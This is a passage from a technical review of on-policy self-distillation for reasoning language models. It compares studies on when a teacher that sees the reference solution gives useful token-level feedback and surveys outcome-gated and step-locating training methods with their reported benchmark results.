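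This follows from the published formula, but nobody has measured how often it happens in training. Zhao and colleagues found that the cap made training more stable. The cap can't explain all the losses from self-distillation, because Qiu and Agarwal's student still ended below its starting score in a single run without it.

### How a known answer can mislead

The teacher's probabilities depend on the student's text as well as on the solution. After "4 × 15 =", even a teacher with the correct solution in its prompt may favour "60". Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on 4,096 tokens per attempt instead of 1,024. Their explanation is that later tokens become predictable to the teacher once it has enough of the student's text, so it penalises them less.

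Hübotter and colleagues measured a related effect by adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt and letting the teacher write a new program. The new program produced the same output as the failed one in 30.0% of cases, compared with 10.1% without the attempt in the prompt. Students trained with the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for those trained without it.

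A teacher that is given the answer may also steer a wrong derivation towards it. In the following example, which uses invented probabilities, the student has written "Each crate holds 15 bottles. 4 × 15 = 60." and the reference solution ends with 43. We treat each possible next step as a single token and leave out the cap.

| Next step | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push under forward KL |
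|---|---|---|---|
| "60 − 5 = 55" | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| "60 − 17 = 43" | 0.02 | 0.45 | +0.43 |
| "Wait, the problem says 12" | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 |

Nearly all of the probability the first step loses goes to the second, which reaches the right answer by subtracting 17, a number that isn't in the problem. The 17 comes from working backwards from 43, which the student can't do when it answers alone. An outcome check wouldn't catch the error, because the final answer is correct. With a cap of 0.05, the second step would get a push of −0.01 and the genuine correction +0.06, so the cap would help here.

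Several results show that seeing the solution pulls a teacher's output towards it. When Qiu and Agarwal's teachers wrote their own answers to hard problems, seeing the solution raised their success rate from under 3% to between 41% and 64%. But a third of the answers that improved closely reproduced the supplied solution, and fewer than half were complete arguments on their own. Qiu and Agarwal also cite Harne and colleagues (2026), who found that the teacher's targets can move towards the supplied solution instead of towards correctness. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes *reference hallucination*, in which a trained student justifies a step by citing a reference it doesn't have. None of these studies measured how often a teacher steers a wrong derivation to the right answer.

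The same pull can penalise a correct attempt that takes a different route. In the crate problem, a student might take all five broken bottles from one crate, which leaves 3 × 12 = 36 bottles in the full crates and 7 in the last, for a total of 43. If the reference solution begins with "4 × 12", the teacher may give "3" a probability of 0.05 where the student gave it 0.3. The log-ratio is then −1.79, even though the method works. As *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) points out, a single reference solution determines the target at every position.

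Prompt writers have tried to prevent this. The teacher's prompt in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a request for different approaches and the line "don't be afraid to backtrack or reconsider". Another option is to give the teacher less detail. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a model solved 76.4% of 725 competition problems at least once in eight tries without help, 95.9% with the full solution and 99.4% with only a plan. A review of such methods, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), also favours an intermediate level of detail. A plan can still rule out valid routes, but it doesn't determine the wording of every step.

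### Direct tests on marked mistakes

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether the scores change at a mistake. They collected three models' wrong attempts at logic puzzles and competition mathematics. A grading model marked which sentences were wrong, and two other models had to confirm each mark. Each of the three original models then scored its own attempts twice, once with the correct reference solution in its prompt and once with a solution to a different problem. The difference between the two scores isolates the effect of the correct solution.

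The researchers measured that difference just after the first mistake and compared it with the difference after earlier, sound sentences in the same attempt. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B in standard deviations, as a range over the three problem sets. A useful teacher would have a positive value in the first column of numbers and a negative one in the second.

| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Change in the teacher's distribution | Change in the probability of the student's tokens |
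|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Critique written by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |
| Critique written by Qwen3-1.7B | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |

With the reference solution, the teacher reacted hardly more to mistakes than to sound text. It reacted more strongly with critiques, so the measurement can detect a reaction. The critiques were written using the same reference solution, so the solution contained enough information to find many of the mistakes, but the model had to write out the comparison before its scores reflected it.

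A larger Qwen teacher didn't improve the result. Olmo-3-32B-Think came closest to a useful signal. On the logic puzzles, the reference solution lowered the student's tokens by 0.41 after a mistake, but the teacher's overall distribution changed little (+0.09). The effect nearly disappeared on the mathematics problems.

The measurement begins after the wrong sentence, where a correction would usually start, so it mostly concerns how the teacher treats text that builds on a mistake. On the logic puzzles, at the positions where the reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities most, the teacher's first choice became a word such as "Wait" or "But" 4.9% of the time, both after mistakes and after sound sentences. With GPT-5.2's critique, the figures were 23.9% after mistakes and 7.7% after sound sentences.

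Tests by Qiu and Agarwal help explain how a teacher can be good at finishing an attempt and still give poor feedback on it. For each model size, the researchers cut off 50 flawed attempts just after a mistake and had the teacher finish them. A completion counted as correct only if it repaired or abandoned the mistake and reached a valid solution. This excluded derivations bent to fit the known answer.

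| Teacher | No solution | Solution to another problem | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.5% | 41.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 51.0% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 53.5% | 88.5% |

Showing the teachers the correct solution raised the recovery rate by 22.5 to 26 points. Qiu and Agarwal then asked the teachers whether a given prefix was correct so far, using 200 pairs of sound and flawed prefixes per model size. Even with the solution, the teachers flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the flawed prefixes, and the two larger teachers flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Between 3% and 21% of the replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, which explains part of the failure, but most of the gap remains. A teacher can evidently return to the reference solution without identifying what was wrong with the student's text.

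This test asked for a judgement in words, but distillation uses probabilities, so a further test used those to choose between continuations. The student wrote four continuations of 128 tokens each from a point just before a mistake. Qiu and Agarwal compared the one that the student rated most probable with the one that the teacher's scores favoured most over the student's. Choosing by the teacher's scores raised the eventual success rate by 5.7 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 4-billion one, and lowered it by 1.2 for the 8-billion one. Only the first change was clearly more than chance. So just before an early mistake, the scores of the two larger teachers gave the student almost no help in avoiding it.

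### Sparse guidance in code

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found a similar pattern in failed programs. It examined the token in each program where teacher and student disagreed most. That token was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases. In 45% to 71% of cases, it was unrelated to the program's logic and was, for example, part of a comment.

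*TISD* (2026) tested how often the teacher's preferred token at that position would repair a failed program. Changing only that token repaired at most 1.7% of failures. When the teacher rewrote everything after that point, the repair rate was 7.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 10.5% for the one with 4 billion and 13.3% for the one with 8 billion.

A third variant in the ICML paper inserted the teacher's token and let the student write the rest of the program. This succeeded in 9.9% of cases. The token may have led the student to a better solution even where it wasn't itself a correction. Some successes may also be luck, because a student that rewrites the rest of a program sometimes gets it right without the teacher's help.

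These results concern mistakes directly, but they cover only the largest disagreement in each program. The teacher may have penalised the real mistake too, but less strongly. Training would then contain some correction along with a larger amount of unrelated feedback.

### When the teacher discourages second thoughts

Another group of studies looks at words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often begin a correction. These studies show whether training weakens a habit that might have helped the student fix its first mistake. They can't show whether the teacher missed that mistake, because they didn't mark where it occurred in each attempt.

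Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. The average score on three mathematics competitions fell for all five, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, they also trained with a larger teacher, with and without the solution:

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Student's average score |
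|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| Its own model with the solution | 30.8% |

Training with the larger teacher improved performance, but training with the same teacher lowered it when the teacher could see the solution, although every training run limited attempts to 4,096 tokens. Performance fell mainly when the trained models could write long answers. When their answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did about as well as the original models or better.

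Zhao and colleagues report gains where Kaur and colleagues found a loss, and the use of thinking mode during training may explain much of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues trained on attempts written with thinking mode off. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, its average score hardly changed (59.1% to 59.0%), but training on attempts written with thinking mode on lowered it to 53.2%.

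One of Kaur and colleagues' examples comes close to the strong form of laundering. In an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". A teacher with answer information in its prompt gave those two tokens log-ratios of −1.96 and −4.97 and favoured words that carried on without the objection. Without that information, the same teacher had favoured such words. In another attempt, which ended correctly, the informed teacher gave a "but" a log-ratio of −12.70. These are selected passages, and Kaur and colleagues don't say whether the objection in the failed attempt would have led to the right answer.

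Across 7,200 pairs of attempts from before and after training, words associated with backtracking fell by 23.5 per attempt, mostly because answers got shorter. Per 1,000 tokens, backtracking words fell only about 2%, from 6.45 to 6.29, while words for checking fell by 17%. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't shown that the loss of these words caused the lower scores.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing a cause in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They first measured how a solution changes what a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model writes, by counting how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "perhaps". The model used these words an average of 182.5 times per answer without help, and 8.8 times when its prompt included a full solution with the reasoning that led to it.

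They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its correct answers. Training on answers written without help lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. All the training answers were correct, so the difference can't come from learning wrong answers. In on-policy self-distillation with full solutions, the score on the same test fell by about 40%.

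To test the role of doubt, Kim and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning and penalised the ten words even in correct attempts. The answers became shorter and the scores fell, though by less than in self-distillation. Because the penalty changed both the length of the answers and the amount of doubt, the test doesn't fully separate their effects. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an earlier and much smaller test, in which fine-tuning one model on correct answers without expressed doubt lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 3.3%, or from five problems solved to one.

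These results may be compatible with the gains Hübotter and colleagues report on science questions and code. Kim and colleagues note that the chemistry data contained only six main types of problem, and that the programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, though with extra hidden tests. A student that has practised a type of problem needs less doubt to solve it again. When Kim and colleagues trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on those problems with much shorter answers. With 512 problems it fell behind reinforcement learning, and even after training on the full set of 14,000, the student scored lower on unseen competition problems than it had at the start.

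Changing the teacher can undo some of the damage. Chen and colleagues adjusted the teacher's internal activations so that it cited the reference less and reconsidered more. This improved accuracy over ordinary self-distillation and returned both habits to the original model's levels. Qiu and Agarwal tested a version of the method that gives less weight to feedback the teacher could give only by seeing the solution. It scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while the standard method scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. The solution can therefore help in training if the student doesn't also learn the confidence that comes from having it.

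### Giving early feedback less weight

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, asked where in an attempt the informed teacher's suggestions are worth following. They took correct attempts by Qwen3-4B and found positions where the teacher was unsure what should come next. At each position, they inserted the teacher's preferred alternatives and let the student continue without seeing the answer. They had the student continue rather than the teacher because the teacher, with the answer in its prompt, could recover from almost any alternative.

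The student could still reach the correct answer from 271 positions and usually failed from 8 others. The failures tended to come early. After allowing for differences between problems, a randomly chosen failure has an 83% chance of coming earlier than a randomly chosen position from the other group. With only 8 failures, the 95% interval runs from 66% to 95%. Measures of the teacher's uncertainty did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

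The researchers therefore gave early tokens less weight in training. If $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the attempt's length, its weight is

$$w = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{-(x - 0.3)/0.1}}$$

A token 5% of the way through gets a weight of 0.31, and one 80% of the way through gets 0.99. Compared with equal weights, this weighting raised the score by 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and 1.1 on AIME 2025 but lowered it by 0.6 on another competition, HMMT 2025. The average over four tests rose by only 0.4 points.

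Every attempt in the test was correct, so this finding doesn't directly concern early mistakes. It shows that a student often can't use an early suggestion from a teacher that has the solution. If such a teacher did flag an early misreading, the weights would reduce that correction to about a third of its strength. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* recommends the opposite, training only on the early part of an attempt, but its teacher was a larger model without the solution. A teacher without the solution may become less reliable late in a long attempt, while one with it may suggest early steps that the student can't complete. Position alone is therefore a poor guide to which feedback to keep, and neither rule checks whether the feedback leads the student to a correct answer.

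## Using a check of the final answer to decide what to distil

Checking the final answer shows whether an attempt succeeded, which a token's score and position do not. Several methods from 2026 use the result to decide how much of the teacher's feedback to apply to an attempt. Their papers all report gains over ordinary distillation, although some methods learn mostly from failed attempts and others limit their use of them. The check can reveal a mistake that the teacher missed, provided the mistake changes the final answer and the student sometimes avoids it.

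### Adding the two signals

The simplest method adds a token's log-ratio to α times the attempt's outcome advantage (its reward minus the average for that problem). Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* uses this sum by default. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the later MiMo-V2.5 also uses it, to keep any single teacher from limiting the student.

The weight α decides which signal wins when they conflict. In the earlier crate example, the student writes "12" 60% of the time and "15" 40% of the time, with outcome advantages of +0.4 and −0.6. Over many attempts, the average push on "15" is

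$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times (r_{15} - r_{12} - \alpha)$$

where $r_{15}$ and $r_{12}$ are the two log-ratios. The table gives this push for three teachers.

| Teacher's probability of "15" | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (it flags the mistake) | −0.430 | −0.478 | −0.670 | −1.150 |
| 40% (it agrees with the student) | 0 | −0.048 | −0.240 | −0.720 |
| 60% (it prefers the mistake) | +0.195 | +0.147 | −0.045 | −0.525 |

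Any positive α corrects a mistake that the student and teacher share. If the teacher prefers the mistake, α has to exceed 0.81.

A large α makes training noisier. With α at 3, every token in a failed attempt gets an extra −1.8, including the harmless "Each crate holds". By comparison, the log-ratio on a token where the models nearly agree may be 0.01. The unwanted penalties cancel only over many attempts.

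The outcome term is also zero when every attempt at a problem fails, because each reward then equals the average. Tiwari and colleagues found that this happened on 14% to 36% of problems at the start of training, depending on the student and the subject. A student that misreads the crate problem every time gets no help from the outcome check, whatever the value of α.

The same researchers tested an equally weighted sum of distillation and reinforcement learning on two students, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In mathematics, the sum scored 13.5% and 21.0%, better than distillation alone (12.0% and 19.3%) but slightly worse than reinforcement learning alone (14.2% and 21.4%). In code, it was slightly better than reinforcement learning alone for the smaller student and worse for the larger one.

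The sum also needs several attempts per problem to calculate the average reward. Tiwari and colleagues used 16. Their reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics took 36 to 39 hours, compared with 4.1 to 4.5 hours for reverse-KL distillation with one attempt per problem. *Motif 3*, which leaves the outcome check out of distillation, also uses one attempt per problem.

Other methods make the teacher's contribution conditional. *OPOD* (2026) adds a process reward to the task reward, and applies the teacher's token-level guidance only where the teacher outperforms the student. The next four methods use the check of the student's final answer to decide how to apply the teacher's scores.

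### Keeping attempts on which the teacher and the check agree

Gan, Li and colleagues propose reward-aligned on-policy distillation (RA-OPD). As Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, describe it, the method first averages the token log-ratios over an attempt. If this average is $G$, and $R$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the rule is

$$m = \mathbf{1}\big[(2R - 1)\,G \ge 0\big]$$

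Training keeps the attempt if $m$ is 1 and discards it if $m$ is 0. It keeps a correct attempt if the teacher assigns it at least as high a probability as the student does, and a failed attempt if the teacher's probability is no higher than the student's. The token scores don't change.

Suppose that in a failed crate solution the teacher scores "15" at −1.39, "60" at +0.35, and every other token at zero. The average is negative, so training keeps the attempt and makes "15" less likely. If the teacher instead misses the mistake and scores "15" at zero, the average is positive and training discards the attempt. But if the teacher scores "15" at +0.41, a few stylistic words at a total of −0.60, and every other token at zero, the average is negative again, so training keeps the attempt and reinforces the misreading.

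In practice, the rule treats correct and failed attempts very unequally. The log-ratio averages to minus the reverse KL, so an attempt's $G$ is usually negative even when the attempt is good. In two training runs, Gan and colleagues found that $G$ was negative for 94% and 92% of attempts, and the rule discarded 49% and 68% of all attempts.

These figures imply that the rule discarded roughly 90% or more of the correct attempts, and that failures made up at least 89% of the attempts it kept in the first run and 76% in the second. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the rule kept nearly all correct attempts at the start of training and more of them later.

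Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the reported average for a 4-billion-parameter student was 45.88 with RA-OPD, up from 40.68 with ordinary distillation. For an 8-billion-parameter student, it was 49.43, up from 44.34. RA-OPD needs only one attempt per problem and added 0.10 hours to a 4.38-hour run.

Gan and colleagues also tested the parts of the rule separately on the larger student:

| Training attempts | Average score |
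|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 26.30 |
| All | 44.34 |
| All except correct attempts with a negative $G$ | 45.31 |
| All except failed attempts with a positive $G$ | 45.83 |
| Only those that RA-OPD keeps | 49.43 |
| Only those that RA-OPD discards | 43.41 |

Training on the discarded attempts alone still produced about 95% of the gain from ordinary distillation. Applying both exclusions gained 5.1 points, about twice the sum of their separate gains. The rule doesn't explain why they should reinforce each other so strongly, so the runs are worth repeating with other random seeds.

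### Ranking correct attempts above failed ones

Hou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-OPD*, compare attempts at the same problem. They require the lowest $G$ among the correct attempts to exceed the highest $G$ among the failed ones by a margin δ:

$$\min_{\text{correct}} G - \max_{\text{failed}} G \ge \delta$$

One version of the method, *margin mask*, discards all attempts at a problem that violates this condition. The other, *margin shift*, raises the scores of the correct attempts just enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose the correct attempts have averages of −0.05 and −0.02, the failed ones have −0.03 and −0.10, and δ is 0.01. The worst correct attempt is 0.02 below the best failed one, so both correct attempts get a bonus of 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.

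Margin shift is therefore similar to the plain sum, but it calculates the bonus for each problem instead of using a fixed α. Gan and colleagues point out that even when the attempts are ranked correctly, training can still discourage the correct ones if every score is negative, or reinforce the failed ones if every score is positive. When all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, there is nothing to rank, so the method reverts to ordinary distillation.

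A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 44.6 on four mathematics competitions with ordinary distillation, 47.7 with margin mask and 48.1 with margin shift. But Yang and colleagues' G-OPD, which does not check answers, reached 48.0 on the same tests.

The full Uni-OPD method also balances easy and hard problems, and it gained 4.1 points in this test. It gained less in other researchers' experiments. Gan and colleagues measured improvements of 0.9 to 2.1 points over ordinary distillation in mathematics, and Tiwari and colleagues measured a gain of 1.0 point for one student and a loss of 0.3 for another. In Gan and colleagues' runs, Uni-OPD took more than three times as long as ordinary distillation because it sampled four attempts per problem.

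### Using less of a failed attempt

*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (OG-OPSD) distils the whole of a correct attempt but only the beginning of a failed one. The rule is based on a handoff test, run on four sets of mathematics problems, that separated correct attempts from failed ones.

As the prefix got longer, the teacher's accuracy stayed stable or improved on correct attempts but fell markedly on failed ones, even though the teacher had the solution. The pattern was the same for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. As in other handoff tests, some of the decline could be because the longest attempts tended to be on harder problems.

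To choose a stopping point, the researchers averaged the teacher's entropy over the tokens up to each position. The averages for correct and failed attempts were almost the same at first, then separated. The researchers used the last point where the two averages crossed to set a cutoff of 100 tokens for every failed attempt.

This cutoff strengthens the correction for an early misreading in a failed attempt, because the loss is an average over the tokens that remain. Attempts in training could have up to 1,024 tokens, and keeping only 100 tokens from one of that length makes each count about ten times as much. A mistake at token 150, which is past the cutoff, gets no direct correction.

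The researchers also use different losses for the two kinds of attempt. At a fixed prefix, forward KL scores a token as $e^r - 1$ and reverse KL scores it as $r$, where $r$ is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the student gives "15" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the scores are −0.75 and −1.39. The researchers use forward KL on correct attempts because its penalty can't go below −1, and reverse KL on failed ones because its penalty has no limit. Neither loss helps with a mistake to which both models give the same probability, because both scores are then zero.

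The implementation's cap of 0.05, which could reverse a correction under forward KL, may also undo some of the stronger penalty. In the three-token crate example, the cap changes the push on "15" under reverse KL from −0.43 to +0.15, which slightly favours the mistake. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

OG-OPSD improved on ordinary self-distillation by 2.1 to 2.7 points across the three model sizes. Mathematics training still lowered the students' scores on a programming test, but by less than with ordinary self-distillation. The 1.7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 32.8 to 24.6 with OG-OPSD and to 18.9 with ordinary self-distillation.

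### Using the teacher only on failures

Tiwari and colleagues start with reinforcement learning and add the teacher's scores only on failed attempts. They first tested whether the teacher's disagreement could identify failed attempts without checking the final answer. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt has more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

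| Test | Disagreement on correct attempts (nats per token) | On failed attempts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.50 |
| DeepMath | 0.188 | 0.184 | 0.49 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.60 |

So disagreement helped to detect failures only in programming, and only slightly. The largest disagreements within an attempt also often fell on ordinary words.

Their method, DiffGate, gives each token the credit

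$$A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,(1 - p)^{\gamma}\,(1 - R)\; 2\tanh(r/2)$$

Here $p$ is the share of successful attempts at the problem, λ sets the strength of the teacher's feedback, and γ sets how quickly that feedback fades as the student improves. The last factor keeps the teacher's score between −2 and +2. The main experiments set λ and γ to 1. DiffGate also divides the outcome advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

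Suppose three of five attempts at the crate problem succeed. Every token in a failed attempt then gets an outcome advantage of −1.10. If the teacher flags "15" with a log-ratio of −1.39, that token gets another −0.48. If all five attempts fail, the outcome advantage is zero and "15" gets −1.20 from the teacher. But if all five fail and the teacher misses the misreading, "15" gets zero, so DiffGate can't correct a mistake that the teacher shares and the student always makes.

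In mathematics, DiffGate's average accuracy was slightly lower than reinforcement learning's, at 13.7% against 14.2% for the smaller student and 21.1% against 21.4% for the larger one. But it raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries, from 28.4% to 29.5% for the smaller student and from 35.2% to 39.1% for the larger one. In code, average accuracy rose by 1.7 and 1.8 points respectively.

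Restricting the teacher to failed attempts seems to contribute little to this result. Removing that restriction but keeping the weighting by difficulty lowered the larger student's average by 1.3 points in mathematics and raised it by 0.6 in code, while the smaller student's average fell by 0.4 in mathematics and 0.6 in code. Keeping the restriction but weighting all failed attempts equally lowered the averages by 2.4 points in mathematics and by 1.3 to 1.4 in code.

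Giving the teacher too much weight also lowered scores. The larger student's mathematics average was between 21.4% and 21.9% for values of λ up to 1, but fell to 19.6% at λ = 2 and 19.0% at λ = 4.

### Why opposite rules can all help

The table shows each method's average mathematics score next to the score for ordinary distillation in the same paper. The tests differ between rows, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

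| Method | Correct attempts | Failed attempts | Attempts per problem; training time | Ordinary distillation → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, Tiwari and colleagues | Teacher's scores plus outcome credit | The same | 16 | 12.0 → 13.5; 19.3 → 21.0 |
| RA-OPD, Gan and colleagues | Kept if $G$ isn't negative | Kept if $G$ isn't positive | 1; 4.48 hours against 4.38 | 40.68 → 45.88; 44.34 → 49.43 |
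| Margin shift, Hou and colleagues | A bonus if they rank too low | Ordinary distillation | 4; 14.41 hours against 4.38, for the full method as run by Gan and colleagues | 44.6 → 48.1 |
| OG-OPSD | Forward KL on every token | Reverse KL on the first 100 tokens | 1 | 42.3 → 44.4; 62.6 → 64.9; 63.7 → 66.4 |
| DiffGate, Tiwari and colleagues | Outcome credit only | Outcome credit plus limited teacher scores | 16; 37 to 38 hours against 4.1 to 4.5 | 12.0 → 13.7; 19.3 → 21.1 |

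Although their rules differ, RA-OPD and DiffGate both take most of their teacher feedback from failed attempts. Their gains are consistent with Armandpour and colleagues' finding that distillation gives failing students a weak push in the right direction. OG-OPSD uses less of each failed attempt, but its teacher has the reference solution, so the teacher's scores may become unreliable at a different point.

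The choice of attempts may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. Training on the attempts that RA-OPD discards improved the student nearly as much as training on the full set, and in Ma's experiment, training only on correct attempts made no clear difference. If most attempts contain plenty of useful feedback, conflicting rules for choosing attempts can each keep enough of it for the student to improve.

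Some of the gains may not come from checking the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues gave DiffGate 16 times as many attempts to train on as ordinary distillation, so reinforcement learning is the fairer comparison. OG-OPSD's gains were measured on three competitions with 30 problems each, so a two-point gain is about two of the 90 problems, although averaging 12 attempts per problem reduces the noise.

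None of these papers measured whether the student became less likely to make a particular early mistake or to build on it. As Ma argued, one verdict per attempt also isn't enough to locate the mistake. *When to Follow the Teacher* avoids this limit by weighting each token the teacher supports according to its effect on the student's expected reward. This requires estimating the reward at each position instead of giving the whole attempt one verdict.

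### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

An outcome check accepts a correct answer even if the reasoning is wrong. This happens with the crate solution that subtracts an invented 17, and with some of the successful shopping attempts in *SCOPE*.

In another success that Gan and colleagues present, the student has to find the smallest positive integer $m$ for which $m^4 + 1$ is divisible by 17². The student notices that 8⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17, then adds the right multiple of 17 to 8 and gets 110, the correct answer. But the same reasoning starting from 2, 9 or 15 would have given 155, 179 or 134, which also meet the divisibility condition but aren't the smallest. The published excerpt doesn't show the student checking these, so it found a valid $m$ without showing that it was the smallest.

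Guessing makes the problem worse. If a student works out 40% of multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it gets 55% right, and more than a quarter of its correct answers are guesses. Half of the questions that OG-OPSD used to train a model on financial images were multiple choice.

A gate that accepts attempts because their final answers are correct passes any flaws in them on to the student. The plain sum rewards every token in these attempts, and margin shift may add a bonus. OG-OPSD distils them in full, so the teacher can still correct a flawed step if it detects one. DiffGate prevents this correction by switching the teacher off. RA-OPD prevents it when the teacher's penalty makes the attempt's average negative, because training then discards the attempt.

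### Weak tests and tasks without one

A program can pass a weak test and still be wrong. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, a model has to find the shortest distance between equal values in a circular list. The program from the student trained with Uni-OPD measures the distance in only one direction. It gives the right result on the example in the problem statement, but in a list of 18 positions it gives the distance from position 13 to position 5 as 10 instead of 8. A check that used only the example in the problem statement would accept the program, and every gate would treat the attempt as correct.

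A check can also reject good answers because of their format. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, Tiwari and colleagues' original 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 14.4%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 7.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the checker probably couldn't extract an option from many of the answers. DiffGate's 33.2% may therefore partly reflect answers in a format the checker could process. The researchers saw no clear evidence that their models exploited weaknesses in the checks used for training, but they didn't do a dedicated audit.

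For qualities such as helpfulness and safety, there may be no final answer that can be checked automatically. When Xiaomi uses reinforcement learning to train models for these qualities, another language model grades the responses against detailed criteria and reference answers. A gate could use such grades instead of an automatic test, but it would depend on the grader's judgement. If the grader is closely related to the teacher, both may accept the same misreadings.

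## Finding where an answer went wrong and correcting it there

Researchers can use process labels, test continuations or a comparison with a correct attempt at the same problem to find the step that made an attempt fail. Several methods from 2026 then change what the student trains on near the suspected mistake. Their papers all report gains, but part of these gains may come from training on less of each failed attempt. None of the methods keeps only the corrections that lead to a correct answer.

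### Labels on individual steps

A process label is a judgment of one step of an attempt. In the failed crate solution, line one is clearly wrong, but line two is harder to judge because 4 × 15 does equal 60. *ProcessBench* avoids this difficulty by marking only the first wrong step.

Labelling a step as wrong can correct a mistake that the teacher shares. If the teacher and student give "15" the same probability, the teacher's feedback gives it zero credit. Subtracting a penalty of 1 at the labelled step lowers that credit to −1, so training makes the misreading less likely. This works even when every attempt at the problem fails and an outcome check has no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

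The difficulty is getting accurate labels. Tan and Hong (2026) note in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that this kind of supervision needs annotations or learned reward models. Results from Theron and from Qiu and Agarwal suggest that a strong outside model can supply fairly good labels, but that a small student can't reliably label its own attempts.

### Finding where the teacher stops recovering

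Running the handoff test at several points in a wrong attempt locates where the attempt went wrong, using only an outcome check. For example, if the attempt has eight steps, the teacher continues 16 times from the end of each step, and the outcome check marks each answer right or wrong.

| Last step in the prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations out of 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

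The largest drop comes after step three, when the success rate falls from 14/16 to 3/16, or by 0.69. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.875 \times 0.125 + 0.1875 \times 0.8125}{16}} \approx 0.13$$

The drop is more than five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the suspect is step four.

Testing all eight prefixes takes 128 continuations, while bisection takes about 48. Bisection first tests continuations that start after step four. Most of them fail, so the mistake is somewhere in steps one to four. Most continuations that start after steps two and three succeed, so the mistake is in step four. Bisection assumes that the success rate falls steadily, so it could give the wrong result if an attempt contains a mistake, a correction and then another mistake.

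A sharp drop in the success rate takes few continuations to find. If bisection samples four continuations per prefix and requires at least three to succeed, it uses 12 continuations in total and would still pick step four about 88% of the time, assuming the measured rates are the true ones. A gradual decline takes many more. If one step lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%, bisection needs 48 continuations at each prefix for that drop to equal two standard errors.

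The test finds the point where this particular teacher stops recovering, which may come later than the first error. The student might misread the problem in step two, and the teacher might still recover until step four builds a long calculation on the misreading. The search would then flag step four instead of step two. A correct step can also cause a drop if it begins a method that the teacher can't finish. If the teacher misreads the problem in the same way as the student, it fails even when it starts from the problem alone, so there is no drop to find.

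The student's own continuations can serve instead of the teacher's, and Tan and Hong prove a result that shows how much there is to locate. If the student solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$p(1-p) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Q_t)\big]$$

where $Q_t$ is the student's chance of success after its next token and the variance is over the tokens it might choose. The left-hand side is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the right-hand side divides it among the positions. In the earlier crate example, where everything depends on whether the student writes "12" (60% of the time) or "15", the total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and all of it belongs to that one token. Elsewhere the choice of token makes no difference to the result.

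### Looking only fifty tokens ahead

Another test takes less compute because it compares short continuations instead of finishing the answer. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) applies it to tokens with a high distillation loss. At each one, the teacher and the student both write 50 tokens from the same prefix, and the test measures how much the two continuations differ. If the models soon write much the same thing, the high loss probably came from a difference in wording.

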